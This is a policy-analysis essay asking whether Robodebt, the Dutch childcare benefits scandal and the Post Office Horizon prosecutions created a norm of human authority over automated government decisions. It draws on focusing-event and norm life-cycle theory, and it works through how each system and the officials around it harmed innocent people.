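# Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the Post Office Horizon prosecutions: did they create a norm of human authority over automated decisions?

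## Focusing events, norms and how to tell whether a norm has begun

In Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the Post Office Horizon prosecutions, government or state-owned bodies acted on computer output against large numbers of people, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Each scandal produced calls to put people back in charge of official decisions. It is harder to say whether those calls have created a norm. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour that draws disapproval when broken, whether or not it is written into law. A scandal can cause a year or two of outrage without creating one.

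Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government demanded welfare repayments from hundreds of thousands of people based on automated estimates of their income. The Dutch tax authority, which used a computer score to help choose whom to investigate, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their childcare allowance. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over cash shortfalls that its accounting system, Horizon, had reported. All three involved automated decision-making in the broad sense that a computer system made, or effectively settled, all or part of an official decision.

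Scholars have developed two bodies of theory that bear on the question, though not with computers in mind. Work on domestic policy explains how a sudden disaster changes what governments attend to, and work on international relations explains how a standard of behaviour spreads from a few campaigners to most states.

### How an event can open the way to a new policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how problems reach the agenda of the United States Congress. He used it loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a policy maker's personal experience, or a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. Under it, a focusing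 event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on a definable area or "community of interest", and policy makers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

People on welfare and people who run post offices are communities of interest in this sense. The suddenness criterion is harder to meet, because the harm in all three scandals built up over years and only its exposure was sudden.

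Birkland uses the term *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) concedes that analysts learn how focal an event was from its effects, which he has generally looked for in the two years that follow. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also attract attention, but they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues say this is because each side of a bitterly contested issue floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave the other no room. They also report that change more often follows accumulated experience, sometimes including that of neighbouring jurisdictions, than a single event. If so, three scandals in three countries within a few years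 of one another might do more than any one of them could have done alone.

Attention alone does not change policy, and Kingdon's larger theory, the Multiple Streams Framework, explains what else has to happen. It describes three more or less independent streams in politics. The problem stream consists of problems competing for officials' attention, which they learn about through statistics, feedback on existing programmes and focusing events. The policy stream consists of proposals, and the politics stream consists of the party balance, interest groups' preferences and the public mood as elected officials read it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces this framework to the "garbage can" model of 1972, in which an organization may have a solution before it has a problem to apply it to.

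A policy window is the short period in which the three streams meet: people pay attention, a workable solution is available, and those in office have the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Policy entrepreneurs, people who put their time and money into advancing a proposal, use the window to attach that proposal to the problem. The solution often has to exist before the crisis does, because attention moves on before anyone can draft one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that most windows close before anyone uses them. It therefore matters whether a worked-out rule on human authority already existed when each scandal broke.

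There is some reason to think that failures of automation can work in this way. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, attributes policy shifts to high-profile incidents of algorithmic discrimination, opacity and surveillance. Its examples are the pushback against discriminatory algorithms in British visa processing, an act on the use of AI in job interviews and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. These responses are narrow, each concerning a particular tool, and do not set a general standard for who decides.

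*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it studied changed the dominant issues on the agenda in their field, and that organized groups often worked to expand or contain the issue afterwards. By 2019 Birkland was more cautious, arguing that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but do not create new policies on their own. Those who want change press their solution while the public is still alarmed, and their opponents do better by delaying until discussion turns to what the solution would cost.

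*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) made this shift from alarm to awareness of cost central to the "issue-attention cycle" it described in American public life. At first, a bad condition exists for some time and troubles only experts and interest groups. Dramatic events then alarm the public, but people are confident that government can solve the problem soon. Gradually they realize how much a real solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They grow discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and a newer issue takes over. The old issue then gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

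He thought three properties made a problem liable to this fate, and the scandals have all of them. First, the people who suffer are a minority, usually under 15 per cent of the population, he wrote. Second, their suffering comes from arrangements that bring significant benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, as automated checking does when it saves public money. Third, the problem does not stay exciting, and little about data matching will hold a television audience once the hearings end.

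Downs noted, however, that the institutions and programmes founded at the height of interest almost always persist, and that a problem which has gone through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention than one the public has never discovered. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this on the organization of the American federal government. They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. In the areas that peaked in the middle of the period, activity after the peak decade averaged 66 per cent above activity before it. The measure is rough, because a reorganization can leave policy untouched, as Peters and Hogwood admit, and an office can outlive a scandal without any norm surviving with it. Still,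 the finding makes it fair to judge the three scandals by the level to which attention falls, since it will fall in every case.

### What a norm is and how one spreads

The standard account of how norms arise is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, doctors or soldiers. A sense of "ought" separates norms from other rules. Following the political scientist James Fearon, they hold that norms are statements of what good people do, or do not do, in given situations. Observers recognize a breach by the disapproval it provokes. Conformity draws praise while the norm is young and no reaction once everyone takes it for granted.

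Norms, like other motives, leave only indirect evidence, which Finnemore and Sikkink look for in the justifications people offer. The United States government took pains to explain why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain this if it had not recognized an emerging norm against land mines. Finnemore and Sikkink also keep the existence of a norm separate from behaviour because, as this example shows, a norm can exist while a powerful state breaks it.

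They describe a life cycle of emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm emerges because particular people, called norm entrepreneurs, set out to persuade others of it. They name and dramatize an issue, and the name they choose can decide the outcome. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while people called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. The campaign gained supporters when it presented the practice as violence against women. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organization that gives them information and access to officials and the media. They may create one, as the founders of the Red Cross did, or work within an existing one such as the World Bank, whose other work then shapes the norm they promote. At this stage, they aim to persuade a critical mass of governments.

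A norm reaches its tipping point when enough governments have adopted it for it to spread without strong domestic pressure. In the evidence Finnemore and Sikkink review, this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, though they offer that figure as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has a theory of why norms tip. Women's suffrage reached that point in 1930, with twenty states, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848. Until then, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. In the next twenty years some 48 countries followed, including countries where nobody was pressing for it. The ban on anti-personnel land mines spread much faster. Sixty states supported it by May 1997, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 behind the Ottawa treaty that December. Which states adopt a norm also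 matters. France and Britain made land mines, so their support counted for more than that of a country with none.

In the cascade that follows, governments conform largely because they want legitimacy at home and abroad and acceptance among their peers, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves. Campaigners and international organizations keep pressure on them by monitoring their conduct and publicizing violations. The norm is internalized when people stop debating it. Much of this happens through professional training, which teaches doctors, lawyers and economists what to value as well as what to know.

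Finnemore and Sikkink warn that many emerging norms never reach a tipping point. Temperance failed despite a powerful international campaign, run by many of the same people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage. According to one explanation Finnemore and Sikkink review, norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they demand legal equality of opportunity. Other explanations are that norms spread best when they are clear and specific, or close to norms people already hold.

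A norm of human authority over automated decisions has mixed prospects on these criteria. The harm in the three scandals was mostly debt, disgrace and lost livelihoods, and it reached its victims through a long chain of software, letters and officials. But the demand is very close to the old and widely held idea that nobody should be penalised without a hearing.

Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the life cycle model treats a norm as fixed once international rules contain it, and ignores domestic actors just when they begin to interpret and reshape the norm. They also note that the model left out "antipreneurs", who defend the existing order against a new norm, and "saboteurs", who undermine an established one. This criticism applies to automated decisions because civil servants, courts and software suppliers settle in daily practice what a phrase like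 "human involvement" requires.

### Three forms of human authority

The human-authority norm is the expectation that a human will make, or be able to change, any consequential decision about a person, and will answer for the result. It has three forms. To distinguish them, suppose a computer calculates that a woman has received 4,000 euros too much in benefits.

When a human decides, an official weighs the calculation alongside other evidence, and no debt exists until the official concludes that there is one. Human override is a weaker requirement, under which the system produces the debt and an official can set the result aside before it takes effect. In human review, a person who can change the decision re-examines it after the letter has gone out and perhaps after deductions have started.

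The forms of human authority place the burden on different people. Review usually depends on the person said to owe the debt, who has to understand the letter, suspect a mistake and complain, all while the debt stands against her. Override depends on an official with the time, information and inclination to doubt the machine, and officials are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Requiring a human decision takes the most staff, and it can amount to signing a figure that nobody has checked. The definition includes the words "who answers for the result" to exclude such signatures. Risk selection, the use of a score or profile to choose which cases officials will investigate, is also hard to fit within the definition, because an official may decide every investigated case in person after the computer has determined who comes under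 suspicion.

A minister, a judge and a campaigner can all endorse "human oversight" and mean different things by it. If clear norms do better than ambiguous ones, this ambiguity is a disadvantage. The norm could also take hold in only one form, most easily as review.

### Joining the two theories

Research on focusing events deals with domestic policy, mostly American, while research on the norm life cycle deals with relations among states. An inquiry can use both because, as Finnemore and Sikkink observe, many international norms began as domestic ones and became international through the efforts of entrepreneurs. Suffrage, for example, started as a demand within a handful of countries. Domestic influence is strongest early in a norm's life, which is when a national scandal would need to influence it. Finnemore and Sikkink also cite legal scholars at the University of Chicago who describe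 entrepreneurs, imitation and cascades within a single society, and they give the decline of duelling among gentlemen of the American South as an example. They allow that shocks can start the process, since wars and depressions lead people to look for new ideas.

Together, the theories describe a path in which an exposure opens a window, a government adopts a rule, and entrepreneurs carry the rule to other governments, which follow in growing numbers. The path can break at any of these points. The window may close before any rule is adopted. A rule may change nothing in the offices that are supposed to apply it, and DeLeo and colleagues caution that new legislation after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it. Or a country may reform its own practices without any other country following.

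### Five signs that a norm is emerging

A third of today's states would be about 65 governments. Three countries fall far short of that, and it would be unreasonable to expect a cascade so soon from scandals that became national affairs only within about the past decade. But an observer can reasonably ask whether a norm has begun to emerge. The test below was made for these three cases and does not appear in the works above, though each sign draws on an argument from at least one of them. The signs differ in value, and an embarrassed excuse may be stronger evidence of a norm than a statute, which is easier to find.

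1. Attention outlasts the event. Two years is the period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects, so the sign requires more than that. Parliamentarians, journalists and auditors should still be raising the issue of human authority over automated decisions after two years, at a level clearly above the one before the scandal, even if far below the peak. Interest only in compensation for the victims does not count, because it can run on for years without touching how officials decide the next case.

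2. A binding rule exists. That means a law, regulation or court ruling that someone can enforce against a public body, as distinct from guidance or a minister's promise. Finnemore and Sikkink regard written rules as a strong help to a norm because they settle what counts as a violation, though suffrage cascaded without international rules. The content matters as much as the force. A rule that guarantees review after the fact is evidence for that form of the norm alone.

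3. New systems follow the standard when doing so is costly. A department that keeps officials in a process it would have struggled to automate anyway gives no information. One that accepts slower decisions, higher staff costs or smaller recovered sums for the sake of human authority gives a good deal. This sign needs some care, since Finnemore and Sikkink separate a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and a department may have other reasons, such as fear of litigation. Cost at least removes the commonest of these, convenience.

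4. People without a stake censure breaches. Victims, their lawyers and opposition politicians will condemn a failure whatever the prevailing standard, because they have something to gain. Disapproval from auditors, professional bodies, members of the governing party or officials in other countries is better evidence that the standard has become a shared one. It is better still when the breach has not yet injured anybody and the critics object to the missing human as such.

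5. Those who breach the standard excuse themselves instead of denying it. This is the test of the land mines in Korea. Orchard and Wiener make a distinction that sharpens it, between disputing whether a norm applies to a case and disputing whether the norm is valid at all. Officials who insist that a caseworker did look at the file, or that their system merely sorts cases and so falls outside the rule, are disputing its application and thereby conceding the standard. Officials who answer that the computer is more accurate than any caseworker, and that nobody needs to check it, are rejecting the standard outright.

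## What the computers and the officials did in the three cases

A demand for human authority makes most sense after failures in which humans lacked it, and the three scandals fit that description to different degrees. The Australian government took officials out of the process. Dutch officials handled the suspect cases themselves, but rules and suspicions left them little to decide. At the Post Office, Horizon did the arithmetic and people did nearly everything else.

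### Robodebt: a year's income spread over 26 fortnights

Australia pays its working-age benefits by the fortnight. In the Robodebt years, recipients who also had a job reported their earnings each fortnight, and their payment fell as those earnings rose. The tax office held a yearly total of each person's earnings, supplied by employers. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had for years compared the two records to find people who had under-reported. A mismatch gave an officer a reason to open a file, but it could not establish a debt because a yearly total does not show in which fortnights a person earned the money. The officer normally had to obtain payslips or ask the employer.

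Under Robodebt, the department averaged a person's income over the whole financial year and based the debt on the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefit. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the scheme for the later royal commission, describes this method in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

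An invented case shows the effect. A student receives a full benefit of A$600 a fortnight from July to December, when she has no earnings. In January she stops claiming and starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight until the Australian tax year ends in June. She has earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, claimed benefit in the other 13, and owes nothing. Averaging puts A$1,000 into all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the calculation runs:

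0.60 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$540 too much in each fortnight on benefit

A$540 × 13 fortnights = A$7,020

She has received A$7,800 in all, properly, and the government now wants nine-tenths of it back.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. Suppose a man on the same benefit earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, hides all of it, and neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. He owes A$7,020. But his yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the formula yields 0.60 × A$400 × 13, or A$3,120, which is less than half what it would charge the honest student.

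The formula gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the many recipients who do not work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. The formula works especially badly for students, because the Australian academic year and tax year do not coincide. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

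An unreliable estimate does limited damage if somebody has to confirm it, but Robodebt required the recipient to disprove it. In the automated version, which began in 2016, a letter asked people to go online and confirm or correct the yearly figure. The software applied the average if they did not respond, or if they confirmed the total without entering their pay for each fortnight. A person could therefore incur a debt by answering truthfully. Anyone contesting the result had to find their own old payslips, and the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11.

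The department's compliance officers had previously worked through about 20,000 of these mismatches a year. By late 2016 the automated system was sending out about 20,000 letters a week. Staff could not have checked files at that pace, and the savings promised in the budget depended on leaving them unchecked.

The error did not begin with automation, however. Services Australia, the agency that has since taken over the department's work, says the programme started as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019. One early name included the words "Manual Intervention". Averaging takes only a division and a subtraction, which an official can do by hand. Automation increased the volume of cases and removed the person who might have noticed that a student had been at university all spring.

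Before the scheme started, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned Human Services throughout January and February 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute that mentioned a possible need to change the law. Ministers approved the scheme on the basis of a Cabinet proposal that did not disclose the plan to use averaging, the scheme's central rule. The royal commission found the proposal misleading.

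People could get human review at the end of the process by appealing to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that re-examined government decisions. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that tribunal members ruled against averaging in numerous cases. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department went on averaging for everyone else until November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary for the staff of a financial regulator.

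Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the number at about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid a total of A$751 million. The average demand was roughly A$4,000, a large sum for someone who had recently been on benefits. The royal commission also heard from the mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

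### The Netherlands: a score, a suspicion and a strict rule

Dutch parents can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the state, and about 583,000 households did so in 2020. Toeslagen ("benefits"), a branch of the tax authority, has run the scheme since 2005. Parents estimate their income, receive an advance and settle up later. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into Dutch anti-fraud policy, said that this mass process moved large financial risks onto parents without properly protecting them.

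In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the government on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing or unforeseen cases. The cabinet refused. According to *Ongekend onrecht* (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials under oath, the cabinet reasoned that Toeslagen had to pay so many people that it must work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament passed the law without the clause, so officials lacked this discretion eight years before Toeslagen used any risk model.

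In 2013 the Netherlands learned that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Political pressure to catch fraud, which had been rising since about 2011, intensified. Over the next six years parents faced four practices that public discussion has often lumped together as "the algorithm": a risk-selection model, the use of nationality, investigations of whole groups and an extreme reading of the law on repayment. Computers played a much larger part in some of these than in others.

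**The risk model** selected which applications a caseworker would examine. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes how it worked. Each month from April 2013 to November 2019, Toeslagen ran its draft decisions on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefit through the model before payment, and the model gave each a score between 0 and 1. The score combined several dozen indicators, including income, benefit debts, the type of childcare and the distance between home and the childcare address. Staff had trained the model on thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged correct or incorrect, so an application scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. Over the years they updated the model with new examples, which changed the weights.

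The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, caseworkers examined every application scoring above 0.8, then as many of the next-highest as they had time for. Toeslagen told the national ombudsman about the 0.8 threshold, and the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reported it in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020).

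The training examples separated correct applications from incorrect ones but did not distinguish honest mistakes from dishonest claims. A high score therefore meant at most that an application probably contained an error, and officials inferred fraud afterwards. Honest people made errors in claiming childcare benefit because it depended on estimated incomes and changing hours.

Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), a later letter to parliament, reports that caseworkers examined about 79,000 people selected by the model between 2014 and 2019, for rent and childcare benefit together. It also states that the model made no automatic decisions about entitlement. The employees who assessed the selected applications always made those decisions, but they knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. Without the reason, they could not conclude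 that a suspicion was unfounded and close the file, although hiding the score might have protected them from automation bias. They checked everything against the law and asked parents for documents while the payment, or the increase the parent had requested, was on hold. New applicants sometimes waited months. If a parent did not send the papers, or if Toeslagen received them and failed to record them properly, Toeslagen wrongly cut the benefit.

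The model's **nationality** indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. A "no" raised the score, though never by enough to select an application on its own. A person with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff added the indicator partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. Toeslagen removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it had stopped predicting errors. At that point nobody had ruled it out on principle. In 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that its use was unlawful and discriminatory. Two years later the Ministerie van Financiën discovered that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality, although its stated purpose was to show how long someone had been in the country.

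Officials also searched by nationality directly, without the model, by filling in a form to request a list. In January 2014 Toeslagen had a tip that 120 to 150 people had filed tax returns with false deductions from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. It responded by pulling the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, 6,047 of them for childcare. The officials who analysed the list found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why the tip had led to an inquiry into thousands of people. The next month, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case had become active again, Toeslagen retrieved the records of all 363 Bulgarians who had claimed childcare benefit in the previous half-year. It classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them letters.

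An analysis of the childcare model found that the thousand highest scores went disproportionately to people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city dwellers, families with an income under €20,000, and people with several children in care for many hours. The Ministerie van Financiën says this is partly because low earners receive the largest benefits, but accepts that bias in the model may have contributed.

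Group investigations did the most to turn parents into suspects without any individual evidence. From 2013 the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team drawn from several parts of the tax authority, looked for intermediaries who organized fraud, often childcare agencies. When it suspected an agency, Toeslagen could stop the benefits of the parents who used it. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that about four in five parents were in the wrong. The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag describes it as a risk knowingly taken with honest parents, who then had no chance of escaping. Signals came from municipal health services, the police and other branches of the tax authority. Staff decided what to do next at a fortnightly meeting, relying on experience because there was no fixed policy. Risk scores played a smaller role. The ministry told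 parliament in December 2021 that CAF investigations had not used the risk model, but corrected itself four months later. A screening team had added scores to its assessments and could pass them to investigators.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Under Toeslagen's strict reading of the law, a parent who could not show that she had paid her full share was entitled to no benefit for the period, rather than a proportionately reduced one. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit is €10,000 and the parent pays only €1,700 of her €2,000 share. She has paid for 97.5 per cent of the care, so a proportionate rule would leave her €9,750 and reclaim €250. Under the "all-or-nothing" approach she would have to repay the full €10,000.

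In the committee's judgment, the law did not require this result. Article 26 of the 2005 act was unclear, and Toeslagen chose the harshest interpretation. Civil servants at the ministry of social affairs warned in August 2013 that full recovery was a heavy penalty for parents who had acted in ignorance. The country's highest administrative court nevertheless upheld the interpretation for years and abandoned it only on 23 October 2019. Until then, judges had full power to consider a parent's appeal but held that the law left them no room to weigh her circumstances.

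Toeslagen also refused payment plans to parents whom it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, traces one route by which the label spread. Caseworkers ticked a box marked "1x1" to indicate that a person's case needed further assessment. Staff at the national collection centre had been given a different explanation of the tick, so they treated it as verified fraud and denied the person a payment plan. The paper also identifies a feedback loop in the data. Once a person was on a monitoring list of suspects, the risk models would flag any new signal about them for a personal check, and until 2019 the same list helped to train those models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

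Officials' conduct is clearest in the criteria the Dutch state now uses to decide who was a victim of individual bias. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) lists five, none of which requires a computer: stopping the benefit without looking at the individual, demanding too many documents, investigating with zero tolerance, failing to ask for what was missing, and refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

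The number of parents who suffered this is still in dispute. About 69,500 applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications database. By the end of 2025 the recovery agency had assessed all of them. Not all were found to be victims, but those who were received at least €30,000 and an average of €40,400. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The ministry rejects this because its records show only that Toeslagen sent a standard letter, not how the parent replied. It refuses to reopen the assessments. The number of recognized victims therefore measures harm under generous rules of proof, which the state adopted because its own files were so poor.

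### Horizon: an accounting error and the people who acted on it

The Post Office runs most of its branches through subpostmasters, self-employed people who work under contract. From 1999 it replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a system built by the computer company ICL, which became part of Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale, withdrawal and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money and stock a branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the subpostmaster counted both. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the system reported a shortfall.

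A shortfall can come from theft, a customer given too much change, a typing mistake or a software fault, and it looks the same on the screen in each case. In 2015, in a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen froze while a member of staff was entering a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and further presses of the Enter key entered the sum again. Horizon recorded £32,000, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Another fault affected transfers of cash and stock between terminals in the same branch. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A High Court judge established much of this in December 2019, and found that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 had been "not remotely robust".

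The Post Office used its contract with subpostmasters to treat shortfalls calculated by Horizon as personal debts. The standard terms made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error. The Post Office applied this to any shortfall they could not explain, although nobody knew whose error had caused it. Horizon's design supported that reading, because subpostmasters had to make good the missing sum or accept it as a debt before they could trade into the next period, and the screens had no option for disputing it.

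Some people who could not pay declared cash that was not there, to keep the branch open while they looked for the mistake. A software fault could therefore lead to a criminal charge for something the accused had really done, because the declaration was false and false accounting is an offence even when no money has gone missing.

From that point on, people made every decision. The Post Office had its own investigators and lawyers, and in England and Wales it prosecuted cases itself, without the police or the public prosecutor. It was also the alleged victim and stood to recover the money. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a shortfall double while she followed instructions from the helpline. The investigator on her case reported that he could find no evidence of theft. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, then dropped that charge when she pleaded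 guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay about £36,000. The offer was hard to refuse because a theft conviction was likely to mean prison.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did contest the theft charge. At her trial in 2010 her defence blamed Horizon, and its expert witness sought data that would have let him test the system. The prosecution relied on a Fujitsu engineer who vouched for Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and Hamilton's in 2021, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

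More than 900 people were prosecuted on evidence from Horizon between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought over 700 of the cases, and other authorities, including the Scottish prosecution service, brought the rest. Many more subpostmasters were never charged but paid shortfalls out of savings, loans or their families' money. By 2025, some 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Inquiry* describes illness, alcohol addiction, bankruptcy and wrongful imprisonment, and notes that some victims died before receiving any compensation.

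### Why a mostly reliable system can accuse mostly innocent people

The Post Office usually defended Horizon by saying that it handled millions of transactions a day and that the vast majority of branches balanced without trouble. That may well have been true, but it had little bearing on the cases in court.

In an invented example, a network has 10,000 branches. In one year, software faults produce a serious false shortfall in 10 of them, and subpostmasters steal in 5 others. The software has worked properly in 99.9 per cent of branches. But the Post Office investigates only the 15 branches that report a serious shortfall, and 10 of those 15 suspects are innocent. A juror who hears that the system is 99.9 per cent reliable will probably think the defendant is 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty. On the shortfall alone, the probability of guilt is only 33 per cent.

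The result depends on how rare theft is, because the more honest the people a system monitors, the larger the share of its accusations that will be false. Even if the software produced only 5 false shortfalls a year, half of the suspects would still be innocent. For 19 suspects in 20 to be guilty, it could produce no more than about one false shortfall every four years across the whole network. If subpostmasters stole from 500 branches a year, the original 10 errors would hardly matter. But the Post Office chose its subpostmasters with care, and many had put their savings into the business, so theft should have been uncommon.

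Other evidence can make up for the flaws in such a process. An investigator who finds the missing money in a bank account has grounds that do not depend on the software. If the investigator finds nothing and proceeds anyway, guilt is no more likely than it was before. Guilty pleas like Hamilton's made this worse, because each one was recorded as a confirmed theft or fraud and made the next shortfall look more suspicious.

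The same reasoning applies less precisely to the Dutch group investigations. The 80/20 assumption concerned how common wrongdoing was among parents at a suspected agency, and officials acted on it before examining the parents. The reasoning does not apply to Robodebt, where the error was not rare. Averaging gave the wrong result for anyone who had correctly reported uneven earnings.

### Where the humans were

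Neither Robodebt nor Horizon used machine learning. Robodebt applied a fixed formula, and Horizon was a bookkeeping system with faults. The Dutch risk model did learn from examples, but it did not decide claims. A rule that covered only systems that learn from data would not have applied to Robodebt or Horizon.

In Robodebt, the government removed the human check. Once the scheme was automated, no official had to decide that a debt existed or look at the figure before it reached the recipient, so in ordinary cases no human made or overrode the decision. Recipients could still get a review if they knew how to ask for one. The important human decisions came from the officials who designed the scheme and kept it running after tribunal members had told them, case by case, that its method was unsound.

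Dutch parents who came under suspicion, by contrast, dealt with humans at every stage. Most claims went through without a caseworker, but a caseworker assessed each claim that the model selected, officials heard objections and judges heard appeals. When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens visited Toeslagen in 2019, one stated aim was to find out whether the service had broken the European restriction on decisions based solely on automated processing. The three breaches it reported all concerned nationality. A ban on purely automated decisions does little where a person decides each claim that the computer has singled out. The caseworkers did not know why a claim had been selected and, as they and the courts understood the law, had no discretion over the amount. The definition used here also requires the human to answer for the result, and the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag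 found that for too long nobody at the top of the civil service or the government took responsibility for the whole.

Investigators, lawyers, magistrates, judges and juries were in charge throughout the Horizon cases, so nobody needed to restore human control. Any of them could have asked what evidence besides the computer's figure showed that money was missing. They had more formal authority over the outcome than the officials in the other two cases, and the consequences for innocent people were the most serious of the three.

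In all three countries, the burden of proof fell on the individual. Recipients in Australia had to account for their income in fortnights several years earlier. Parents in the Netherlands had to produce papers that Toeslagen had sometimes already received and mislaid. Subpostmasters had to show what was wrong with software whose error records they had never seen.

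## How the failures became scandals and what the inquiries asked for

People who must disprove a computer's figure on their own seldom learn that thousands of others are trying to do the same. This is one reason all three failures went on for years after someone had described them accurately in public.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Early 2015 (pilot); mass letters from late 2016 | 2005; group investigations from 2013 | 1999 |
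| First public warnings | December 2016 | 2010–11 | May 2009 |
| Defeat in court | 27 November 2019 | 23 October 2019 | March and December 2019 |
| Peak of attention | October 2022 to July 2023 | December 2020 to January 2021 | January 2024 |
| Inquiry report | July 2023 | December 2020 and February 2024 | July 2025 (first volume only) |

The decisive rulings in the three unconnected court cases came within eight weeks of one another at the end of 2019. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing rule it had upheld for years. In London, the High Court found that Horizon had been unreliable. The Australian government conceded before trial and agreed to Federal Court orders against a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, who had sued with the help of legal aid lawyers. Carney (2026) writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*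 that, as a consequence, a debt based on averaging alone was "irrational" in the legal sense.

In the Netherlands, public attention peaked some 15 months after a judge found that officials had been wrong. It peaked about three years after such a finding in Australia and four years after one in Britain. A judge's finding was evidently not enough to make a focusing event.

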